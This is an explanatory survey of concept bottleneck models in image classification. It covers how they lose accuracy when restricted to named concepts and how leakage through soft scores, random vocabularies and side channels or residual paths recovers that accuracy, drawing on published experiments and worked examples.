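# Concept leakage and side channels: how concept-based models recover accuracy outside their named concepts

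## Concept bottlenecks and the accuracy they lose

A concept-based model predicts human-named concepts from its input and uses them to predict a label. Given a photograph of a bird, it might estimate whether the wings are dark and whether the beak is hooked, then use those estimates to predict the species. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species through thousands of unnamed internal numbers. In the strictest design, the concept bottleneck model, the label prediction should depend only on the concepts, so that a person can see which concepts a prediction was based on and correct any that are wrong.

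Research groups built models of this kind for faces and animals around 2009, but end-to-end neural networks, which learn to predict the label directly from the input, soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 works that followed, most of them on images. The accuracy gap remains, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four basic problems of current models.

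### From photograph to species

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor, g, maps the input x to one number per concept, and a label predictor, f, maps those numbers to the label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f receives information about the photograph only through the concept numbers. The concept predictor is typically a large network, and the label predictor is typically a single linear layer. For each species, this layer multiplies each concept number by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone who wonders why the model chose "crow" can check which concepts scored high and how heavily each is weighted for crows.

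Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model from an existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. Training then needs examples annotated with both their true concepts and their true species. The concept loss measures the error in the predicted concepts, and the label loss measures the error in the predicted species. There are three ways to combine these losses.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor learns to predict the true concepts from photographs, and the label predictor learns to predict species from the true concepts. The two are combined only at test time, when the label predictor receives predicted concepts instead of the true ones it was trained on.

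Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the label predictor on its outputs. The label predictor can therefore adapt to errors that the concept predictor makes regularly.

Joint training fits both at once by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is a weight of zero or more. A very large λ approaches sequential training. At λ = 0, the concept loss drops out and what remains is an end-to-end network whose middle layer has no tie to the concepts. In between, the label loss also shapes the concept predictor, and it can push the "dark wings" score towards whatever value helps to identify the species.

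Koh and colleagues compared these modes on two tasks. One was identifying bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and, in its usual version, 112 yes-or-no concepts. The other was grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The "standard" model in the last row trains without any concept loss. The X-ray results are root mean square errors, so lower is better.

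| Training | Bird species accuracy | Knee grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the bird task and not at all on the knee task. Knee accuracy probably holds up because radiologists use these same clinical concepts to assign the grade, so little that matters for the grade falls outside them. The loss on birds comes from requiring the units to match the named concepts. The layer's narrowness doesn't explain it, since the standard model has the same narrow layer and removing it changed the error only from 17.5% to 17.3%. On birds, the joint model recovers most of the lost accuracy by letting the label loss adjust the concept scores, with λ at only 0.01. Its concept predictions are no worse, with 3.1% wrong against 3.4%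 for the other two bottleneck models.

### Hard concepts, soft concepts and interventions

For each concept, the concept predictor normally computes a probability, say 0.9 for dark wings. A model with hard concepts passes only 0 or 1 to the label predictor, while a model with soft concepts passes the probability itself or another real number, such as the unbounded score from which the network computes the probability. A hard model can also draw many sets of zeros and ones from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting label predictions, as in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022). Usage differs slightly between authors. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, reserve "hard" for independently trained models and "soft" for jointly trained ones.

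An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. If a pale bird stands in shadow and the model gives "dark wings" a 0.9, a birdwatcher can set it to 0 and see whether the predicted species changes. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts on the knee X-rays reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB they corrected related concepts together, because a person who can see the wing colour can correct every wing-colour concept at once.

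### What a vocabulary leaves out

Information theory can measure exactly how much about the label a concept set fails to capture. The label's entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about the label in bits, where p(y) is the probability of label y. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is the average amount by which knowing the concepts C reduces that uncertainty. H(Y|C) is the entropy that remains once C is known.

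Now suppose that this person may also look at the input X. Uncertainty then falls from H(Y) to H(Y|C,X), and the fall divides into two steps, first learning the concepts and then looking at the photograph:

I(Y;C,X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

The second term is the information about the label that the photograph still adds once all the concepts are known. It is never negative. A faithful bottleneck, which passes on only the values of the concepts, must lose this information. A bigger network or longer training does not help, because the label predictor never receives it.

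Havasi and colleagues use the identity to define a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available label information that the concepts hold. It runs from 0, when the concepts carry no information about the label, to 1, when I(Y;X|C) = 0. One complication is that annotators sometimes know things that a photograph does not show, such as the belly colour of a bird seen from behind. Such a concept raises accuracy when a person supplies it, even though no model could have read it from the image.

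### Four species and one concept

Suppose four species are equally likely. Species 1 and 2 have dark wings, and species 3 and 4 have pale ones. In each pair, one species has a hooked beak and the other a straight one. A clear photograph is enough to identify the species with certainty.

The label has an entropy of 2 bits, since two evenly split yes-or-no questions pick out one species in four. If the vocabulary contains only "dark wings", this concept gives 1 bit and the photograph would add 1 more, so completeness is 1/2. A hard 1 tells the label predictor that the bird belongs to species 1 or 2 but gives it no basis for choosing between them, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Blind guessing would reach 25%, and a network with free use of the photograph would reach 100%. Adding "hooked beak" makes the vocabulary complete and removes the 50% limit.

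Accuracy does not rise or fall in fixed proportion to bits. Suppose the one concept were a red crest that only species 1 has. It would give about 0.81 bits instead of 1, but the ceiling would still be 50%, because the model would always be right about species 1 and right a third of the time about the other three. The ceiling here depends on how many distinct combinations of values the concepts can take. With k binary concepts there are at most 2^k combinations, so accuracy on L equally likely classes is at most 2^k / L. By this count, two hundred species need only eight binary concepts, provided each species has a different combination. CUB has 112. If those are not enough to distinguish the species, the reason is what the concepts describe and how reliably a photograph shows it.

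### How complete are the two main test sets?

Whether CUB's vocabulary is complete depends on which annotations one uses. In the original dataset, crowdworkers labeled 312 attributes in each photograph, with one worker per label. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same values. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. Each species then has its own fixed pattern of concepts, which identifies the species and makes the set complete by construction.

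In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the annotations of individual photographs agree with the species-level values on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Birds turn away, males and females differ, and crowdworkers make mistakes. When they trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, the best one named the right species in 37.5% of cases. This is not a strict upper limit, since the annotations are noisy and a photograph can show degrees that a yes or no does not record, but it is about half the accuracy usually reported for concept bottleneck models on CUB. Those models also match the species-level concept values about 97% of the time, well above the 82% that an accurate reading of each photograph would give. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can reach 97% only by recognising the species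 and filling in its typical features, whether or not they are visible.

The second common test set comes from hospital records. The task is to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15 (16 classes), which alerts staff to patients who may be deteriorating. Havasi and colleagues defined 22 concepts for it, such as "severe hypotension", which adds three points to the score, and "mild fever", which adds one. The concepts determine the score, so the concept set is complete, and experimenters can make it incomplete in a controlled way by withholding some of the vital signs.

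A bottleneck can be less accurate than other models even when its concept vocabulary is complete. Havasi and colleagues tested models on CUB with all 112 concepts, and a hard model reached 79.5%, against 82.7% for the best soft one. They attribute the gap to the usual practice of predicting each concept separately, which ignores that some combinations, such as fur with scales, do not occur. Predicting the concepts one after another, with each prediction using the earlier ones, raised the hard model's accuracy to 81.7%. Better engineering can therefore recover part of the lost accuracy without any new information, but not the part due to I(Y;X|C).

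### The legibility cost, open and hidden

A model can lose accuracy when it may use only concepts that people can name. In the four-species case, accuracy falls 50 points, from 100% for the unrestricted network to 50% for the model that uses only "dark wings".

A developer can accept the lower accuracy of a concept bottleneck, or let unnamed information make up the difference while the model still displays its concepts. That information may travel inside the concept scores, which is leakage, or along a separate unlabelled path, which is a side channel. The hidden loss is the part of the accuracy loss that this information removes from the reported figure. For example, if a four-species model shows only "dark wings", which alone supports 50% accuracy, but scores 80%, the visible loss is 20 points and the hidden loss is 30.

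Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in its tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes this hidden signal, so the recommendation may shift for reasons unrelated to grade.

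*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independently trained bottleneck with only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts reached 47.6% accuracy on species. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the named concepts almost equally well, so a user looking at the predicted concepts would have little reason to suspect a difference. Some of the 25.7-point gap may be due to the training mode, because the first model's label predictor learned from true concepts but had to use predicted ones when tested. Most of the gap is still hard to explain without the 500 units.

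Espinosa Zarlenga prefers the second model, arguing that concept vocabularies are usually incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. On this view, the restricted model explains no more than the other and is wrong far more often. This is a fair argument for allowing the extra units, but the displayed concepts still do not fully account for the prediction.

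It is not settled how much accuracy a model must lose to be legible. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects a small concept set for each task. Its models matched the accuracy of an unrestricted teacher network on most of six image datasets and came within two points on two others, which suggests that much of the usual loss comes from poorly chosen concepts. But accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a model can reach the same accuracy by using information outside its named concepts. In one test by Tapli and colleagues, models of a common linear design scored above 85% on a 100-class image task when their "concepts" were random strings of letters, and again when they were terms from Roman law.

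## How concept scores carry more than the concept

Two photographs can both show dark wings and still get "dark wings" scores of 0.95 and 0.70. Hard concepts turn both scores into 1, but soft concepts keep the difference. If one species tends to get the higher score and another the lower one, the label predictor can use this difference to tell them apart, although both have dark wings. This is leakage, and it can arise even when the concept predictor was trained without species labels.

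### A probability reflects distance from a boundary

A concept predictor usually ends by computing a weighted sum of the image's features z, s = w·z + b, and converting it into a probability, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The points where s = 0 form the decision surface, which separates "yes" from "no". The size of s is proportional to the distance from this surface, and on either side, every distance gives a different probability. Thresholding the probability at 0.5 preserves only which side the image is on. The original probability also records how far the image lies along the direction w, so it carries some of the input's geometry.

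*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half. The clusters sit at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each half contains both labels equally often, so the true concept doesn't help predict the label. Applying a sigmoid to the height gives the clusters concept probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Rounding these to 0 or 1 removes the information that separates the labels, but the unrounded values distinguish all four clusters, so a label predictor can learn which values go with which label. In the experiments, label accuracy was 49.5% with hard concepts and 85.6% with soft ones.

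In a variant of the test, the concept was false for every point, so the concept predictor could learn only to predict "no". The hard model's accuracy stayed near chance at 47.4%. The soft model reached 98.1% because the network's confidence in "no" varied from point to point.

### Odd and even digits

The best-known demonstration uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a bottleneck model to predict whether a digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, and kept odd and even digits in equal numbers. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. A label predictor given their true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

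The model was trained sequentially, so the concept predictor was not trained to predict odd or even. The extra accuracy came from how the images are distributed. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it tends to get a higher "is 4" score even though neither digit is a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues looked at the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. An image's position along it predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. This position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" scores and −0.67 with the "is 5" scores, so the scores gave the label predictor an approximate measure of it. In a close repeat of the test, Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% accuracy with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones.

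The amount of leakage depends on details unrelated to the concepts' meaning. In another of Mahinpei's tests, the data had two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and a network with direct access to the features reached 99.3%. A sequential bottleneck reached 95.9%, more than 20 points higher than the true concepts, although its concept predictor was right only 87.0% of the time. When the researchers mapped the concept outputs to the range from 0 to 1, the bottleneck's accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and the task were the same in both versions, so neither figure measures how relevant the concepts are to the label.

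### Random concepts, soft and hard

If scores leak because they preserve geometry, concepts with no meaning should leak too. To test this, Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random flat cut through the space of pixel values. An image has the concept if it falls on one side of the cut. The task was again to tell odd from even. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

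| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. With 100 random concepts, soft scores close most of the gap to 99%, and their lead over hard concepts grows from 3 points to 14.

The results in the hard column are also well above 50%. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so a random cut tends to leave most of the zeros on one side. Several cuts divide the images into groups, some of which contain mostly even digits. Under a strict definition this is not leakage, because the hard values here are the true values of the random concepts. But it means a model can predict well from concepts that describe nothing a person would recognise.

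Lockhart and colleagues write that thresholding scores into hard concepts prevents leakage completely, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that some leakage will remain in any form of representation. Thresholding removes a score's distance from the boundary, but it does not control which parts of the image put the score above or below the threshold. A network that recognises the species and fills in its typical features, as Saralajew and colleagues found on CUB, passes on information about the species even if it outputs only zeros and ones.

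The same researchers also tested where this information enters. An ordinary image network can draw on the whole photograph for each concept, including the background and other body parts. When they replaced it with a network whose features each depend on a small patch, the species accuracy that a classifier could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% that the annotations of individual photographs support. Training the concept scores on the species task as well raised this accuracy again but made the concept predictions less accurate. Even with small patches, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the head.

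### Why joint training rewards leakage

In sequential training, leakage is a by-product. Joint training gives the concept predictor a reason to produce it, and the four-species example, with "dark wings" as the only concept, is small enough to work out the exact incentive. Suppose that the model gives each species its own score instead of a faithful 1 or 0:

| Species | Dark wings? | Faithful score | Leaky score | Concept loss of leaky score |
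|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 0.1 | 0.105 |

The concept loss is −ln p when the concept is present and the model gives it probability p, and −ln(1 − p) when it is absent. The faithful scores have a concept loss of zero, and the leaky ones have an average loss of 0.308 nats. A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, so one bit equals 0.693 nats.

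The label loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species. With faithful scores, the label predictor can at best give each species in the pair a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the missing bit from the previous section. Leaky scores are different for all four species, so the label predictor can identify each one with near certainty and the loss can fall almost to zero.

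With the concept loss weighted by λ, the joint loss is 0.693 for the faithful scores and 0.308λ for the leaky ones, so leaking gives the lower loss whenever λ is below about 2.25. At λ = 1, it reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. Leaking also raises species accuracy from 50% to 100%, but concept accuracy does not change, because every dark-winged bird still scores above 0.5 and every pale-winged bird below it.

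A larger λ favours a fainter signal, but in this idealised case no finite λ removes the incentive to leak, because scores closer to 0 and 1 can still distinguish the species while adding less concept loss. If the scores for species 1 and 2 are 0.99 and 0.97, with 0.03 and 0.01 for the other pair, the concept loss is only about 0.02 nats, and leaking lowers the total loss up to a λ of about 34. With 0.999 and 0.997, the limit is near 350.

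Many models pass the label predictor the unbounded score s instead of the probability, which enlarges small differences between probabilities near 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, for example, correspond to scores of about 4.6 and 3.5. The gap is still about 1.1 for 0.999 and 0.997, so the concept loss can shrink towards zero while the signal stays the same size. In practice, noisy photographs, penalties on large weights and limited training time restrict how far this can go. Mahinpei and colleagues nevertheless found strong leakage in a jointly trained toy model that lacked one of three concepts.

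*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two standard terms that describe the problem. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about it, and minimal if it contains only that information. The leaky scores are sufficient, since a threshold recovers the true concept every time, but they are not minimal. The concept loss rewards sufficiency but penalises additional information only when that information makes the scores less confident, and the calculation above shows that this penalty can be small.

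### When any words will do

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent models take their vocabulary from a language model and their scores from a vision–language model such as CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space, and a phrase's score is the similarity between its vector and the picture's. A vocabulary can then contain thousands of phrases, not all of them sensible. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the published concepts for recognising birds (*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*).

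Replacing meaningful concepts with random phrases may do little harm to accuracy if there are enough phrases. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared bird descriptions written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random ones identified species as well as the descriptions did. Their accuracy changed little with 256 phrases but fell sharply with 64. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random phrases when many were used, but better when few were.

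The number 512 matters because the picture's embedding in this experiment has 512 entries. A smaller case shows why. Suppose an embedding had only two entries, a for how dark the wings are and b for how hooked the beak is, and that two meaningless phrases gave the scores

s₁ = 2a + b and s₂ = a − b.

Then a = (s₁ + s₂) / 3 and b = (s₁ − 2s₂) / 3. A label predictor is also a weighted sum, so it can undo the mixing and use the wings and the beak, whatever the two phrases mean. Recovering d entries takes d phrases whose vectors point in independent directions. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work because their vectors are nearly perpendicular, while the vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions and so repeat much of the same information.

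With fewer than d phrases, the loss of information is gradual. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound for concept layers with random weights. Take any weighted sum of the embedding's d entries, with weights w, and approximate it as well as possible from k random concept scores. The average squared error is at most

v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d,

where v is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. For an embedding of 512 entries, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero.

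Classification needs less than this, because the right class only has to score higher than the others. Wang and Paschke (2026) state in Proposition 4.1 of *Concept Flow Models* that classes separable by flat boundaries in the embedding very probably remain separable after projection onto random concepts, once the number of concepts is of the order of d. Far fewer can be enough for an easy task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 64 random dictionary phrases gave 89.8% accuracy and 512 gave 92.6%, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier with direct access to the embedding.

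Wang and Paschke also compared random phrases with phrases a language model had written for the task. The language model's phrases came from LaBo, a method that generates many candidate phrases and selects the most useful. All the models compared used the same 512-entry embedding.

| Dataset | Classes | Phrases | Random phrases | LaBo phrases | Embedding itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
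| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 101 | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

On ImageNet-1K, where the phrases outnumber the embedding's entries, well-chosen phrases gain less than a tenth of a point. On birds they gain 13 points, so the choice of words can matter when classes differ in fine details and there are fewer phrases than entries. Even there, the gain does not show that each phrase works as its name suggests, because a relevant phrase may just point in a more useful direction. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, a model of the usual design recognised a cat partly through "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

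Some models train a linear layer to reproduce CLIP's scores from another network's features instead of using CLIP's scores directly. Tapli and colleagues point out that a linear concept layer followed by a linear label layer is equivalent to a single linear layer. If the vocabulary is large enough, the model can therefore become an ordinary classifier on the features with words attached, which explains their result with random strings and Roman law. They then made the concept predictor nonlinear by setting negative values to zero. With this change, the relevant vocabulary reached 85.5% on the same 100-class task, and random words lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The random vocabulary must therefore still have reached about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

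### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Because random concepts are most useful in large numbers, one remedy is to limit how many concepts a prediction may use. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor. At an NEC of 5, each class uses five concepts on average, few enough for a person to check, even if the model has hundreds.

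Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from an object detector that locates each one in the image. They compared it with a concept layer of random weights, using CLIP features and an NEC of 5 for both. VLG-CBM reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the random layer reached 67.6%. The figures were 60.4% and 25.4% on birds, and 59.7% and 18.0% on ImageNet. The gap is wide when each class may use only a few concepts, but it nearly vanishes with a large vocabulary.

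The limit also makes explanations more complete. Explanations of other models often show only the five concepts that contribute most to a prediction. To find out how much the omitted concepts matter, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of predictions for Label-free CBM, a widely used earlier model, and 81% for LaBo, but only 0.12% for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5.

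A low NEC limits how many leaky scores each class can combine, but not how much each score can leak, so it is less effective when the embedding already encodes the label. In another test on birds, the features came from a network previously trained on the same 200 species. At an NEC of 5, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and only 53.5% for Label-free CBM. The network's features already group the photographs by species, so even random mixtures of them contain a lot of information about the species, and the label predictor can choose the five most useful out of 512.

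Wang and Paschke restrict the concepts by arranging the decision as a tree, with a separate set of phrases at each branching point. On CIFAR-10, the model first separates animals from vehicles and then makes finer distinctions. Their proposition implies that random phrases could preserve all the classes only if there were many at every branching point. With 60 phrases in total, random ones gave the tree 76.5% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for the usual design, while relevant phrases gave the tree 91.6%. At an NEC of 5, the tree reached 90.7% and a standard model 85.9%. Some of the phrases the tree used were still wrong, such as "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards but helped it correctly recognise bowling.

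### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Random vocabularies are an extreme case. In a more realistic case, the concepts are sensible but the labels come from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) instead of people. Debole and colleagues tested this by giving every model the same expert-written vocabulary and changing only the source of the concept labels and how each model learned from them.

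They used three tasks. In Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, the model detects a red pill-shaped object. In CelebA, it predicts a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as glasses or hair colour. In CUB, it identifies bird species using the usual 112 concepts. Their leakage score is 0 if the predicted concepts never support the label better than the true concepts do, and can rise to 1.

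| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, answering yes or no | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarities, used directly (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarities, learned by a new layer (Label-free CBM) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, every model predicted the label well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.95 and 0.99. They predicted the concepts much less well, as measured by AUC, the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The expert-labelled model averaged 0.75 and the others between 0.32 and 0.51. Averages far below 0.5 are odd, because they would mean that many concepts score higher in pictures without them, so the ranking is probably more reliable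 than the exact values. The expert-labelled model still leaked, mostly through a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald".

On Shapes3d, the two models with the least leakage also performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.52, while Label-free CBM reached 0.96. Yet only about a third of CLIP's positive concept labels for these scenes were correct, and CLIP identified only about a third of the concepts present. With labels that poor, Label-free CBM's success must depend largely on other information in its concept scores, which is consistent with its leakage score of 0.64.

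The low figures for CUB are harder to interpret. The score counts leakage only where predicted concepts predict the label better than true ones do. CUB's 112 true concepts are already enough to identify the species, which leaves little room for improvement, however much a model relies on evidence unrelated to the named feature. Label-free CBM had an F1 score of 0.68 on birds, almost equal to the expert-labelled model's 0.69, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91. A leakage score of 0.01 can hardly mean that its concepts explain its predictions.

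Some of the leakage may come from the concept labels. Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained a concept, and their prompt began by naming the image's class. In the original VLG-CBM method, the detector searches each training image only for concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. In both cases, the labels can reflect the class as well as what the picture shows, so a concept predictor that learns them accurately will also learn some information about the class. These two sources have the highest leakage on CelebA, at 0.99 and 0.92. Their low scores on Shapes3d do not rule out this explanation, because the labels there were too inaccurate to be of much use.

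## How side channels and residual paths are built

With leakage, concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Developers can also give that extra information a separate path. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that the main designs for this path are all versions of one model.

### The general form

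The model computes two things from the input x: the named concepts, c, and an unnamed quantity, z, which is the side channel. The label predictor receives both. The probability of label y is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c,z),

where the sum runs over all possible values of c and z. Many models compute just one value of c and one of z for each photograph. The formula then reduces to f(c, z), a label predictor with some extra inputs.

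In the four-species example, c is "dark wings", and training might turn z into a detector of hooked beaks. Together, c and z identify the species of every bird. But z could also encode the species itself as a number from 1 to 4, and then the label predictor can classify every bird without using c. Both models are 100% accurate and show the user the same concept. A simple label predictor does not prevent this. If it is a weighted sum, a user can see that z has a large weight, but not what z represents. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish functional interpretability, which means that a person can follow how the inputs combine, from representation interpretability, which means that the prediction uses only inputs a person can understand.

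They switch the channel off by replacing p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every photograph, so the photograph can affect the label only through the concepts. The simplest choice is the average of p(z|x) over the training images. If half of all birds have hooked beaks, the beak unit is then as likely to be on as off, and the model has to guess between species 1 and 2. When z is a long vector, they use the average vector. The label predictor may not have been trained on any such vector, so part of any fall in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

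A channel can also be useful when no concept is missing, because it can make up for a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose the concepts are wing color and beak shape, and the task is to separate birds with either dark wings and a straight beak or pale wings and a hooked beak from all others. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can compute it. A side channel can supply one unit for each of the two combinations, and a weighted sum of these units solves the task.

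### Extra units beside the concepts

The simplest design widens the bottleneck by adding unlabelled units alongside those for the named concepts. The label predictor takes all of them as input. Because nobody has annotations for the missing concepts, the extra units can learn anything useful only from the label loss, so developers train the whole model jointly.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether an extra unit learns a concept missing from the annotations. They generated data from three independent random numbers. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. The model had annotations for two concepts and a free unit for the third. Over repeated runs, the free unit predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the unit then tracks the concept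 in reverse, so it may have learned the concept in some runs. But the result varied too much to rely on. The free unit also sometimes held information about the named concepts. Even with this side channel, the named units still leaked, predicting concepts other than their own with AUCs above 0.6.

In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) train the unnamed units on a second task. A small network receives the units' values and a set of image features, and is trained to predict whether both come from the same photograph. This pushes the units to retain information about the image as well as the label. On CUB, their main model has 112 named units and 144 unnamed ones. For each photograph, the model sets the weakest half of the unnamed units to zero.

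Correcting a named concept does not change the extra units. If they already identify the species, the label predictor can keep using them. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) found that corrections had little effect on the accuracy of a hybrid model that combines named concepts with extra units.

### Unnamed concepts that are either 0 or 1

Havasi and colleagues restrict each unnamed unit to 0 or 1, like a hard concept that nobody has named yet. They train the model to maximise

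log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)],

where E is the average over values of z drawn from p(z|x). The first term rewards accurate concepts and the second accurate labels. In the second term, c is the true annotation, so the label loss gives the model no direct reason to distort its concept scores, as it does in ordinary joint training. It can still affect any layers that the concepts and the channel share.

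Because z can only be 0 or 1, the usual method of following gradients through the network does not work. Training instead uses a standard substitute, the REINFORCE estimator. The model samples several values of z and raises the probability of those that led to a high probability for the correct label.

The experiments used 20 unnamed units for the hospital scores and 100 for the birds, because adding more did not significantly improve the results. Eight binary units are enough to distinguish 200 species, so the bird channel can still encode the entire label. Its size alone therefore does not prevent the model from predicting the species without using the named concepts.

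To switch the channel off, Havasi and colleagues train a small network that estimates z from the concepts alone. Accuracy then matched that of a model built without a channel. This method can give different predictions from Debot and Marra's fixed average. Suppose half of all birds have dark wings, and three quarters of dark-winged birds but only one quarter of pale-winged birds have hooked beaks. The fixed average gives every bird a 50% chance of a hooked beak, so the model cannot distinguish between species 1 and 2. The small network gives a dark-winged bird a 75% chance, so the model predicts species 1 and is right 75% of the time.

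Both methods use only the concepts as evidence. Debot and Marra object that the small network is hard to interpret. Concepts can also affect the label through this network, so if the label predictor is a weighted sum, its weights no longer show the concepts' full influence.

### A residual fitted after the concepts

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build a concept model on the embedding e of an already trained network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it and find a flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. The concept score is the embedding's position along the direction perpendicular to this boundary. They then train a label predictor g, which is a weighted sum of these scores with few nonzero weights.

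If the result is less accurate than the original network, they freeze the concepts and g, and fit a second weighted sum, r, which reads the whole embedding. The class scores become

g(c) + r(e),

and training adjusts only r. This is a residual in the strict sense, since it learns to correct what the concepts got wrong. Dropping r restores the earlier concept model exactly.

The order of training lets g use the concepts to predict the label first, but r can still use information that the concepts already contain. As in the linear models that Tapli and colleagues examined, g(c) is a weighted sum of the embedding, and so is g(c) + r(e). Because r can make up the difference between g's weights and those of any other linear classifier, the combined model can, with enough training, match the best linear classifier on the embedding, whatever the concepts are. The choice of concepts affects only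 how the score is divided between g and r.

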